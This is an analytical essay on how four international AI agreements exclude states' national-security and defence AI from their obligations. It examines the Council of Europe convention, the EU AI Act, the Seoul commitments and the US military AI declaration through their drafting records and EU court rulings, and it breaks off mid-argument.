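# National-security exclusions in international AI agreements

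## The four instruments and whom they bind

A national-security exclusion is a clause or design choice that keeps a state's security-related AI outside the obligations of an agreement. Governments have concluded or brokered several AI agreements since 2023, and most contain such an exclusion in some form. Armed forces already use AI. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Palayer and Bruun (2025) describe growing diplomatic attention to AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and point to reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine.

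Observers disagree about why states excluded their own national-security activities. Some cite the limits of the European Union's legal powers, or the concessions needed to get enough governments to join a treaty. Others argue that military AI should be negotiated separately, or that rules should apply to the companies that build the most capable models. Critics reply that the exclusions exempt some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

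This argument relies mainly on four instruments. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, and the EU's AI Act is a law. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Political Declaration on military AI is a statement of good practice that the United States drew up in 2023 for other states to endorse.

### Binding law and political commitments

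An exclusion has legal effect only where an agreement creates obligations in the first place, and two of the four create none.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and consent normally takes two steps. Signature expresses a government's approval of the text. Ratification, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament, is the formal act that binds the state. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it need not carry out the treaty's provisions. Many treaties also require a minimum number of ratifications, and until that number is reached, the provisions don't bind even the states that have ratified.

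An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, without ratification, once their ministers and the European Parliament have adopted it.

A political declaration creates no legal duties, so a state that endorses one and later ignores it breaks no law, though it may have to explain itself to the other endorsing states. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the military declaration neither alters the endorsing states' obligations nor adds to them. Their reading carries some weight because Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration. The wording is consistent with it, since the declaration's ten measures set out what states "should" do, while most articles of the Convention use "shall". Existing law still applies to the same armed forces, above all international humanitarian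 law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

### Who made them and who has joined

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted the Framework Convention. According to the Data Phoenix report *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*, all 46 members took part, as did the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American states. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. As a framework convention, it sets general principles, such as transparency, accountability and privacy, and lets each party choose how to apply them.

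The Convention binds the states that become parties, and the EU. Each party must apply it to AI that public authorities use, or that private actors use on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For the rest of the private sector, a party must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely on the AI Act. Enforcement is light. Parties report on what they have done, maintain independent oversight bodies at home, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

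Article 34, one of the final clauses, forbids reservations, except one for federal states. A reservation is an individual exception that a state attaches when it joins a treaty. A government that wanted to keep its security agencies out therefore could not do so through a reservation. The exception had to be in the treaty itself, where every party can use it.

The AI Act is strictly a law rather than an agreement between states, although national governments negotiated it with the European Parliament. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The Act bans a few practices outright, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems and lighter ones on others, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It binds those who supply AI on the EU market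 and those who use it there, including public authorities, wherever they are headquartered. Much of the Act does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

The Seoul commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments secured them from 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, Abu Dhabi's G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes them as "voluntary commitments". They cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.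 The companies' main promise is to publish a safety framework for severe risks. A company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered, may test models, advise on risk thresholds and receive information that the company does not publish. The text gives governments no duties concerning their own AI.

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty companies. In December 2025 the research group METR counted twelve companies with published policies, all of them among the twenty, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By that count, eight had not published the policy they promised. Ten states and the EU agreed to a separate document at Seoul, the Seoul Declaration, which affirms their cooperation on AI (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending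 the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

The Political Declaration is the oldest of the four and the only one written for armed forces. The United States announced it on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague, won little support, and revised it. By 1 November 2023 it had 32 endorsements. Later that month, a launch statement with the same title as the Declaration (U.S. State Department, 2023) listed 45 states besides the United States, including Germany, Japan, Türkiye, Libya and Malawi. China was not among them, as Wang noted in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, and neither was Russia. Palayer and Bruun put the total at 58 at the end of 2024.

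Endorsing states met in Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups. According to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The endorsements still stand, but the United States, which wrote the Declaration, no longer convenes meetings on how to carry it out.

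Chinese participation shows how much it matters whom an instrument addresses. China has not signed the Convention and did not join the Declaration at its launch, but three Chinese companies have joined the Seoul commitments, which do not apply to the Chinese state's own programmes.

The exclusion takes a different form in each instrument:

| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Who has duties | Position of the state's security AI |
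|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Binding on parties once in force; not yet in force | States and the EU, mainly for their public authorities | Parties may leave out national security; defence is outside the scope |
| EU AI Act | Binding; applies in stages until 2028 | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU, public bodies included | Outside the scope if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security |
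| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Twenty AI developers | No exclusion clause, because governments have no duties at all |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Endorsing states, for their armed forces | Military AI is covered, but without legal duties |

### What the two binding instruments cover

The Convention and the AI Act both cover a large amount of government AI, including systems that decide who receives a welfare payment, assist a judge or help the police identify a suspect.

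In the Convention, this follows from the basic rule on public authorities, which has no exception for any civilian branch of government. A party must also give people a way to complain when an AI system has violated their human rights, and enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially shaped. These provisions make most sense when applied to states, because states make most decisions about benefits, visas and detention.

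The AI Act covers the same activities through Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert, names law enforcement among them, along with recruitment and credit scoring. The annex also covers public benefits, border control and the courts. The Annex III rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator. Until then, the Act limits police mainly through its list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025 and restricts live facial recognition in public places.

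Both instruments exclude national defence and national security. National defence means the armed forces and matters directly tied to them. National security is broader and means the protection of the state itself, including the work of intelligence services. The exclusions generally do not cover public security, which means ordinary policing and protection from crime.

The legal position of the same software can depend on who uses it and for what. For example, a police force, a domestic intelligence service and an army might all use one face-recognition program. The police force uses it to find a burglar, which is public security, and both the Convention and the Act cover that use. The intelligence service uses it to follow a suspected foreign spy, which is national security. The army uses it to identify enemy commanders, which is national defence.

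The law is of limited help in drawing these lines. The Convention addresses national security and defence in separate paragraphs. A party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to national security but may choose to, while defence falls outside it altogether. The Convention defines neither term, and its only definition is of an AI system. Each government will therefore initially decide for itself which of its activities count as national security.

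The Political Declaration covers some of what the other instruments leave out. Steene and Jenks read "military AI capabilities" broadly, to include payroll and recruitment software, decision aids for commanders and the processing of intelligence and surveillance data, as well as weapons. But the Declaration's measures are for states' "military organizations". In many countries, civilian intelligence services are outside the armed forces, so their AI can fall outside all four instruments unless the government chooses to apply the Convention to it. General human-rights law still applies to these services.

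### The Convention's status in late 2026

The Convention has not entered into force. Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. News coverage from autumn 2026 mentions no other ratifications.

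Of the 21 signatories, 15 are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are non-member states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The remaining signatory is the EU, which signed on the opening day. No EU member state has signed separately. States are still signing slowly, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania did so in 2026.

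The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* says that five states must ratify, which is slightly inaccurate because the treaty requires "five signatories", and the EU is a signatory but not a state. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states. The treaty will take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If all four ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the Convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

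No government has yet needed to invoke the Convention's national-security clause, because none is yet bound by the duties the clause would exempt it from. The AI Act is the only one of the four instruments that is binding law in force today, so evidence of how an exclusion works in practice has to come mainly from the Act.

The treaty database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the Convention but not ratified it, and that France has not signed in its own name. Its column for entry into force is empty. Some websites give a different account. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reports that the Convention passed the threshold for entry into force after ratification by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others, and gives 1 November 2025 as the date it takes effect.

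## The case that security lies outside European institutions' powers

The simplest explanation for the exclusions in the two binding instruments is that the drafters had no choice. The EU and the Council of Europe can act only in the fields that their member states have assigned to them, and the states have kept national security and defence for themselves. On this view, the exclusions only recorded a limit that would have applied anyway.

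For the EU, the argument starts from the Treaty on European Union (TEU). Article 5 limits the Union to the powers that the treaties confer on it and leaves the rest to the member states. Article 4(2) requires the Union to respect each state's essential functions, including protecting its territory, maintaining law and order, and safeguarding national security. Its last sentence specifies that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

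Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The article also mentions law and order, but other treaty articles let the EU legislate on policing, and it has done so for decades. This difference would explain why the AI Act covers the police but not the intelligence services.

For defence, the case also rests on Title V of the TEU, which sets up a common foreign, security and defence policy. Governments mostly decide that policy by unanimity, and the treaty rules out legislation in the field, so ministers and the European Parliament can't run it through an ordinary regulation.

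An AI Act that ignored the limits on the EU's powers over security would have been open to legal challenge. In 2006 the EU Court of Justice annulled the Council decision approving an agreement to pass airline passengers' data to the American border authorities. The EU had relied on its power to regulate the internal market, and the Court held that this power did not cover transfers made for public security. The AI Act rests mainly on the same power, now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

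The Council of Europe's limit is older and blunter. Under Article 1(d) of its 1949 Statute, matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of the Council of Europe". Article 3(4) of the Framework Convention repeats this sentence but replaces "the Council of Europe" with "this Convention". According to the official explanatory report, the drafters took the language from the Statute, and other international law still applies to military AI.

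### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the AI Act has three sentences, which recital 24 explains. *Article 2 Scope*, an online edition by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the article and the recital side by side. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. It gives the legislators' reasons and helps courts interpret the articles, but creates no rights or duties of its own.

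Under the first sentence of the exclusion, which concerns powers, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not "in any event" affect the member states' competences concerning national security. This nearly restates Article 4(2) TEU. If legal limits were the only reason for the exclusion, the legislators would not have needed to add anything further.

The second sentence excludes AI systems as well as state powers. The Act does not apply to systems "where and in so far as" someone supplies or uses them "exclusively" for one of three purposes: military, defence or national security.

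The phrase "where and in so far" makes the exclusion depend on the activity, so a system is not permanently exempt because an army once bought it. Under recital 24 of the AI Act, if someone later uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever uses the system must ensure it complies.

The phrase "placed on the market, put into service, or used" covers a product from first sale to daily operation, so the exclusion benefits the company that sells a targeting system as well as the army that operates it. The words "with or without modification" mean that an intelligence service can use an unmodified commercial product and still be outside the Act.

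"Exclusively" is the main restriction, since a supplier that also markets the system for civilian or police work must comply with the Act.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" means that the exclusion depends on what the AI is used for, not who uses it. A private contractor that uses AI to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence service is outside the Act to the same extent as the service itself. A defence ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for a civilian office job is not exempt merely because it is a defence ministry.

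The Act can normally apply to systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU if their output is used there. The third sentence of Article 2(3) exempts these systems when the output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, a company outside Europe might run satellite images through its own software and sell the results to a European intelligence service.

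The Act defines none of the three excluded purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) pointed out in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) that the EU treaties do not define "military purposes" either. They use many other phrases, such as "operations having military or defence implications". ECNL asked whether a military force that uses face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission has a military purpose. Recital 24 now treats humanitarian purposes as non-military, but it does not settle whether peacekeeping is military.

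### The reasons in recital 24

The legislators justified the military and the national-security exclusions separately, and gave more than one reason for each.

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion of military and defence AI by citing Article 4(2) TEU and the special character of national and EU defence policy. Because international law governs that policy, the recital calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. It justifies the national-security exclusion by citing the member states' sole responsibility for national security under Article 4(2), the "specific nature and operational needs" of security work, and the national rules that already apply to that work.

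Only part of the recital's reasoning concerns legal power. Calling international law "more appropriate" compares two sets of rules and prefers one, which implies that the other could at least conceivably have applied. Operational needs are a reason not to regulate intelligence services, whoever has the power to do so. A legislature that lacked a power altogether would hardly need to explain why using it would be inconvenient. However, lawmakers often add reasons they don't need, so the recital alone cannot show which one motivated them, and the drafting record is more informative.

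### How national security joined the military exclusion

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" (Article 2(3)) and had no exclusion for national security. A recital narrowed the military exclusion to uses that fell under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy.

The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation (it is separate from the Council of Europe). The governments' first written comments are in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper dated 18 November. The Netherlands asked for an explicit exclusion of national security, "as it is an exclusive member state competence". Slovakia feared that a court challenge to the regulation might succeed, and wanted the Council's lawyers to check whether the treaties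 gave the EU enough power for the proposal. Its examples included private companies supplying AI to national-security bodies.

These comments support the argument from legal limits, because the two governments raised questions of power before anyone had much reason to look for a pretext. The French comment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with that argument. France proposed a recital saying that the regulation was without prejudice to Article 4(2). It reported that the Commission considered national security outside the regulation "by nature", but that several institutions feared the EU Court of Justice would disagree unless the text was explicit. If the treaty limit had been beyond doubt, an express exclusion would have added little.

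Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, added an exclusion for national security to the text in November 2021. The new wording excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), Slovenia's account of the talks, describes this as the main change to the scope and gives the treaty as the reason, although it mistakenly cites Article 4(2) of the TFEU.

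Most of the reasoning in today's recital 24 was in place by the summer of 2022. The draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) already based the national-security exclusion on Article 4(2) and operational needs, but it based the military exclusion only on the nature of defence policy and the suitability of international law. The final recital adds Article 4(2) as a ground for the military exclusion. The drafters therefore cited the treaty limit for the military exclusion only after they had settled on that exclusion and given another reason for it.

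National ambassadors to the EU approved the Council's position on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported at the time that the exemptions reflected "the will of a number of Member States".

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings, including leaked minutes, obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the meeting that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. By then the exclusion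 had been in the Council's drafts for a year, so France was defending a clause that other governments had also wanted, and the Dutch request of 2021 had been at least as direct.

According to the same minutes, France, Italy, Bulgaria and Hungary, which all supported the security exclusion, joined Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia in November 2023 in asking for a longer list of crimes for which police could use live face recognition. Treaty limits can't explain this request, because policing is within the EU's powers and these governments wanted more freedom there too. The four supporters' legal argument may still be sincere, but the request suggests that they would have wanted the security exclusion anyway.

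Parliament's position of June 2023 had no national-security exclusion. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called "trilogues". Talks on the Act's scope on 2 and 3 October 2023 failed. Two weeks later Spain, which then chaired the Council, suggested compromises in a note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). One option was "simplified wording closer to the Treaty", under which the Act would be without prejudice to the states' responsibility for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". Another was to keep the defence exemption and soften the part on national security. Spain added that the recitals could refer to the relevant case law.

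If a softer text would have been closer to the treaty, the Council's exemption was further from it. The final clause and its recital also omit the words "in line with EU law" and a reference to the case law, which would have pointed readers to the Court's earlier rulings.

The Council did soften its text for a time. The draft it tabled at the last trilogue in December 2023, which Henning published in *The Member States’ Wish List*, mentions national security only in the first sentence, which preserves the member states' competences. The sentence that removes whole systems from the Act mentions only military and defence purposes. The law adopted on 13 June 2024 mentions national security in all three sentences, so the negotiators restored it after the draft was tabled. Henning does not identify who asked for this. Nor do Maggiore and colleagues, though an unnamed source in Parliament told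 them that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

Under a clause that only preserves national competences, a court must decide how far those competences extend. Replacing it with a clause that excludes systems by their purpose settles much of that question in advance, including for private suppliers.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended Article 2 but left the exclusion in paragraph 3 with its 2024 wording. It rewrote paragraphs 2 and 7 and added a paragraph 13, all of which deal with product-safety law and personal data. Because the amendments were meant to simplify compliance for companies, the unchanged wording is little evidence of whether Parliament has come to accept the exclusion.

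### The court rulings

The French worry about the Court came from two cases that the EU Court of Justice decided on 6 October 2020. In both, governments had made almost the same argument, that security lies outside the powers of European institutions.

*Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to hand communications data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store data about practically everyone's communications. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of messages. Several governments told the Court that these laws protected national security, that Article 4(2) TEU reserved national security to them, and that EU privacy law therefore did not apply.

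The Court disagreed. It accepted that member states define their own essential security interests and choose how to protect them, but held that a measure's national-security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The EU's ePrivacy Directive regulates how telecoms companies handle data, so a national law ordering them to store or hand over data concerns an activity the directive already covers.

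The ruling left the states one area that the directive does not cover, where an intelligence service intercepts communications with its own means and imposes no duties on companies. National constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to such interception.

The Court still gave national security great weight, but as a justification that judges could examine. *La Quadrature du Net* defined it as the state's interest in preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. This interest weighs more than the fight against ordinary crime, so it can justify more intrusive measures. A state may even order companies to keep everyone's data, provided that it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, the order is limited in time, and a court or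 independent body can review it.

Part of the French case concerned a practice close to AI. French law let the authorities require companies to run automated analysis on their traffic data to detect possible terrorist activity. The Court allowed this under similar conditions and added others: the criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a human had to re-examine each positive result before anyone acted on it against a person. So in 2020 EU law already set conditions for one kind of algorithmic surveillance for national security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all of national security lies beyond the EU's reach.

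Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments. Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas the AI Act extends it to private companies with the words "regardless of the type of entity". The Court's interpretation of the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation, so a future judgment could narrow Article 2(3). The article traces the clause to 2021, when, soon after the rulings, the member states put a nearly identical exclusion into their draft of a new ePrivacy Regulation, which the EU never adopted. This sequence suggests that governments were trying to use legislation to regain what they had lost in court.

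ECNL reached a similar conclusion before the Act was final. It argued that the Act would set basic requirements for products, such as accuracy and security, but would not regulate national-security policy, because member states would remain free to decide how their security services used those products. ECNL's proposed amendment would have allowed exemptions for national security only "without prejudice to the application of Union law".

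Defenders of the exclusion have a good reply, much of it drawn from the Court's own reasoning. The Court's 2020 decision in *La Quadrature du Net* depended on the wording of the ePrivacy Directive, which covers what telecoms companies do. The Court distinguished its 2006 case about airline passengers, which concerned the older Data Protection Directive. That directive excluded processing for public security, defence and state security regardless of who did it, so the exclusion applied even though private airlines were handling the data. Article 2(3) of the AI Act resembles this older, broader wording, and the legislators appear to have learned which wording the Court would respect.

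The judgments establish that an otherwise applicable EU law does not automatically stop applying when national security is involved, but they do not require the EU to make every law cover national security. If Parliament and the Council had the power to regulate the companies that supply intelligence services, they could also choose not to.

This is probably enough to defend Article 2(3) against the charge that it is unlawful, though the Court may eventually disagree. But it weakens the argument from legal limits, because anyone who defends the clause as a legitimate choice concedes that the EU could have chosen otherwise, at least for systems that private companies build, sell or run. The claim that the EU had no power is strongest for AI that a state develops and operates entirely by itself. The Verfassungsblog article notes that security agencies often lack the money and skills to build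 such systems without industry, so they may be a small part of the field.

In 2006 Ireland asked the Court of Justice to annul an EU directive that made telecoms companies store data for criminal investigations, arguing that the EU had wrongly used its internal-market power to adopt it. In 2009 the Court upheld the use of that power because the directive regulated what companies had to store, not how the police used it. (In 2014 it struck the directive down as a disproportionate interference with privacy.) The AI Act also deals largely with companies and their products. If it had required suppliers of surveillance software to test their products for accuracy before selling them to an intelligence service, that rule would have been much closer to the 2009 case than to the 2006 airline case.

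The practical effect of Article 2(3) is disputed. Other EU law continues to apply, and a security service that obtains personal data from a private company may still trigger data-protection rules, for the reasons the Court gave in 2020. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little practical effect, because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied in the same report that such oversight mostly begins after a violation has happened. The AI Act requires checks before a high-risk system reaches the market, and the exclusion removes this protection.

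### Whether defence is different

The 2020 rulings were about intelligence. The legal argument is partly stronger for defence, because the EU cannot legislate on military operations, and nobody in the drafting record proposed that it should.

Yet EU law has never entirely excluded military matters. Two directives from 2009 regulate how governments buy defence equipment and how companies ship it between member states, and both rest at least partly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Article 346 TFEU lets a state depart from the normal rules where its essential security interests in the arms trade require it, but the state must be able to justify doing so. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that EU limits on working time cover some of a soldier's ordinary duties, such as guard duty in peacetime, but not operations. The EU could plausibly have set product standards for some military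 AI, with an exception for cases in which a government showed that its security required one. The treaties did not clearly forbid this, though it might well have been unwise and would have met fierce resistance.

The Council of Europe's Statute is also less of a barrier than it appears. Article 1(d) has not stopped the organisation's court, the European Court of Human Rights, from ruling on the conduct of armed forces many times. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), for example, the court held that the United Kingdom had failed to investigate properly the killing of civilians by British soldiers in Iraq. Article 1(d) also did not prevent the Council of Europe from opening for signature, in 2018, a protocol that modernises its data-protection convention. The updated text covers data processing for defence and national security, and permits exceptions only if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate.

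The argument holds in a narrower form. The Statute keeps the Council of Europe from taking up defence as a subject in its own right, as a treaty with rules specifically for weapons would have done. A general human-rights treaty that covered armed forces along with every other public authority would not obviously have breached that limit. The AI Convention's drafters took the cautious course and copied the Statute's words. Article 3(4) is therefore the clearest example in the four instruments of a clause with a real legal origin, although the Statute did not make it unavoidable.

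The Statute mentions national defence but not national security, so it cannot explain Article 3(2) of the Convention, which lets parties leave out their national-security activities.

### The instruction to the Commission

When the EU ratified the Convention in 2026, the governments extended the legal argument to the Conference of the Parties, the body in which the treaty's members will meet once it is in force. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), dated 21 April, approved the treaty on the EU's behalf. Under its recital 4, when the Conference meets, the Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on AI activities that relate to the protection of national security interests.

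The recital gives three grounds. The first is that the Convention excludes national-security activities from its scope. This overstates the text, since each party may choose to include them. The second is that the AI Act also excludes them. This is accurate but somewhat circular, because the same governments wrote that exclusion and now cite it as a limit on what the EU can discuss. The third is Article 4(2) TEU, the only one of the three that the governments could not have changed through ordinary legislation.

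The instruction appears in a recital rather than in the Decision's operative articles, so its legal force is uncertain. In practice, though, the Commission has little room to ignore it. The Decision also calls for the Council to be involved in forming every position the EU takes in the Conference.

According to the Decision, the Convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that the EU has exclusive power to conclude it, and "only the Union should become a party". The EU regards itself as having no power to speak on national security. The 27 member states do have that power, but they will not be parties, though each may send a representative to accompany the Commission. The Conference will make recommendations on how to interpret the Convention. If it discussed what counts as national security, parties from outside the EU could debate the matter while the EU's delegation stayed silent.

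The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, the Commission is to propose that the member states join the Convention alongside the EU. Until a member state joins, it can hold its intelligence services to the Convention's standards under its own law, but it cannot promise the other parties that it will.

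## The case that exclusion was the price of a treaty

The Council of Europe's Statute does not explain the Convention's national-security clause, Article 3(2), and the main alternative explanation is bargaining. On this view, the drafters wanted the countries that build the most advanced AI to join, those countries would have refused a treaty that covered their intelligence agencies, and excluding national security was better than losing their participation.

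In an interview with ANSA (2024), Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, made the general case for wide membership, calling the Convention "a bridge for global cooperation" between European states and like-minded democracies elsewhere. Leblanc reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* that the aim of the broadest possible acceptance already influenced the drafting. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) concluded that the Council of Europe's members had "prioritized broader participation rather than a wider scope".

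The idea predates the negotiations. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in 2020 a committee of experts proposed a framework convention as one option and said one of its advantages was that states would be more willing to be bound by it.

These arguments support flexibility in general. Squire Patton Boggs based its conclusion on the rules for private companies, and Schneider was describing why non-European states took part at all. Whether the same reasoning explains the national-security clause depends on who wanted that clause and who resisted it.

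### Who negotiated, and what they could withhold

The committee met in plenary ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part. Observer states such as the United States and Japan could speak but not vote, according to Swissinfo.

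The non-member states had influence because they could refuse to join. The Convention could have entered into force without them, since the 46 member states could have supplied all five required ratifications. But without the United States, the treaty would not have bound the country with the most leading AI developers, and it would have looked like a European text rather than a global one.

Most of the bargaining took place in private. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. According to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), only potential parties to the treaty could attend the drafting group, which met before each plenary. The group settled some of the compromises on scope at the very end, and the plenary had no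 time for meaningful debate. The agreed text was still not public on 18 March 2024, four days after the last plenary (Global Governance Institute, *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, 2024).

The governments' positions remain confidential. In April 2025, the committee's secretariat refused a request for them from Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University. Schneider had defended the secrecy in February 2023, after leaks, arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. Such secrecy is normal in bargaining, and Stoyanova points out that the Council of Europe has long drafted its treaties this way. It also prevents outsiders from matching particular draft clauses to particular governments.

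The Council of Europe's leaked *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022) gives a partial view of the negotiations. It collects comments from seven member states and Japan on the first draft, which excluded AI "used for purposes related to national defense". Japan asked how the scope of this phrase differed from that of "national security", which it considered broader. It also doubted that anyone could sharply separate intended uses while designing a system, since most AI is dual-use. Japan wanted clarity and did not demand a wider exclusion. The United States did not contribute to the compilation.

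### From four options to one clause

The negotiators had still not agreed on national security when they finished their second reading of the text. The draft published on 18 December 2023 set out four alternative clauses, labelled A, A2, B and C, for them to choose from at the third and final reading.

| Version | What a party may do | Activities concerned | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the Convention | AI used "to protect essential national security interests", including foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence | Only if the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
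| Option A2 | Not apply the Convention | Activities that "seek to protect" an essential national-security interest | Only if the activities comply with international law |
| Option B | Take security measures without the Convention limiting them | Measures that the party "determines are necessary" for its national security | Measures must be consistent with the party's obligations under international law |
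| Option C | Restrict provisions of the Convention | Activities "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | Only if the activities comply with international law |
| Final Article 3(2) | Not apply the Convention | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | An "understanding" that the activities comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions |

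Options A and A2 would have let a party set the whole treaty aside for its security work. Option B would have protected a party's freedom to act and, through the words "it determines", let that party decide for itself what was necessary.

Under Option C, by contrast, the Convention would have applied to intelligence services by default, and a government would have needed a reason to restrict a provision. For example, it might have withheld notice from the target of an investigation but still kept records of how the AI system worked and checked it for discrimination.

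The final clause is closest to option A, but the drafters changed that option's wording in three ways, each of which widened the exclusion or weakened its limits.

The drafters first dropped the word "essential". In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, held that "essential security interests" in trade law is a narrower concept than "security interests", and connected it to the core functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and population from external threats. If the word had stayed, critics could have cited that ruling to argue that some security interests were too minor to qualify, although a trade ruling would not have settled the meaning of the AI Convention. Without the word, a government can invoke any national-security interest, including an economic or diplomatic one if its own law defines national security that broadly.

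The drafters also replaced "to protect" with "related to the protection of", so the use of AI no longer has to serve a protective purpose and only needs a connection to one. An intelligence service that uses AI to screen job applicants is not obviously protecting the country, but hiring analysts is related to protecting it. The same could apply to training a model on old intercepts, or to a contractor's maintenance work.

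The third change concerns legality. Options A, A2 and C used the word "if" to make the exemption depend on compliance with international law. Article 3(2) instead exempts security activities "with the understanding that such activities are conducted in a manner consistent with" international law.

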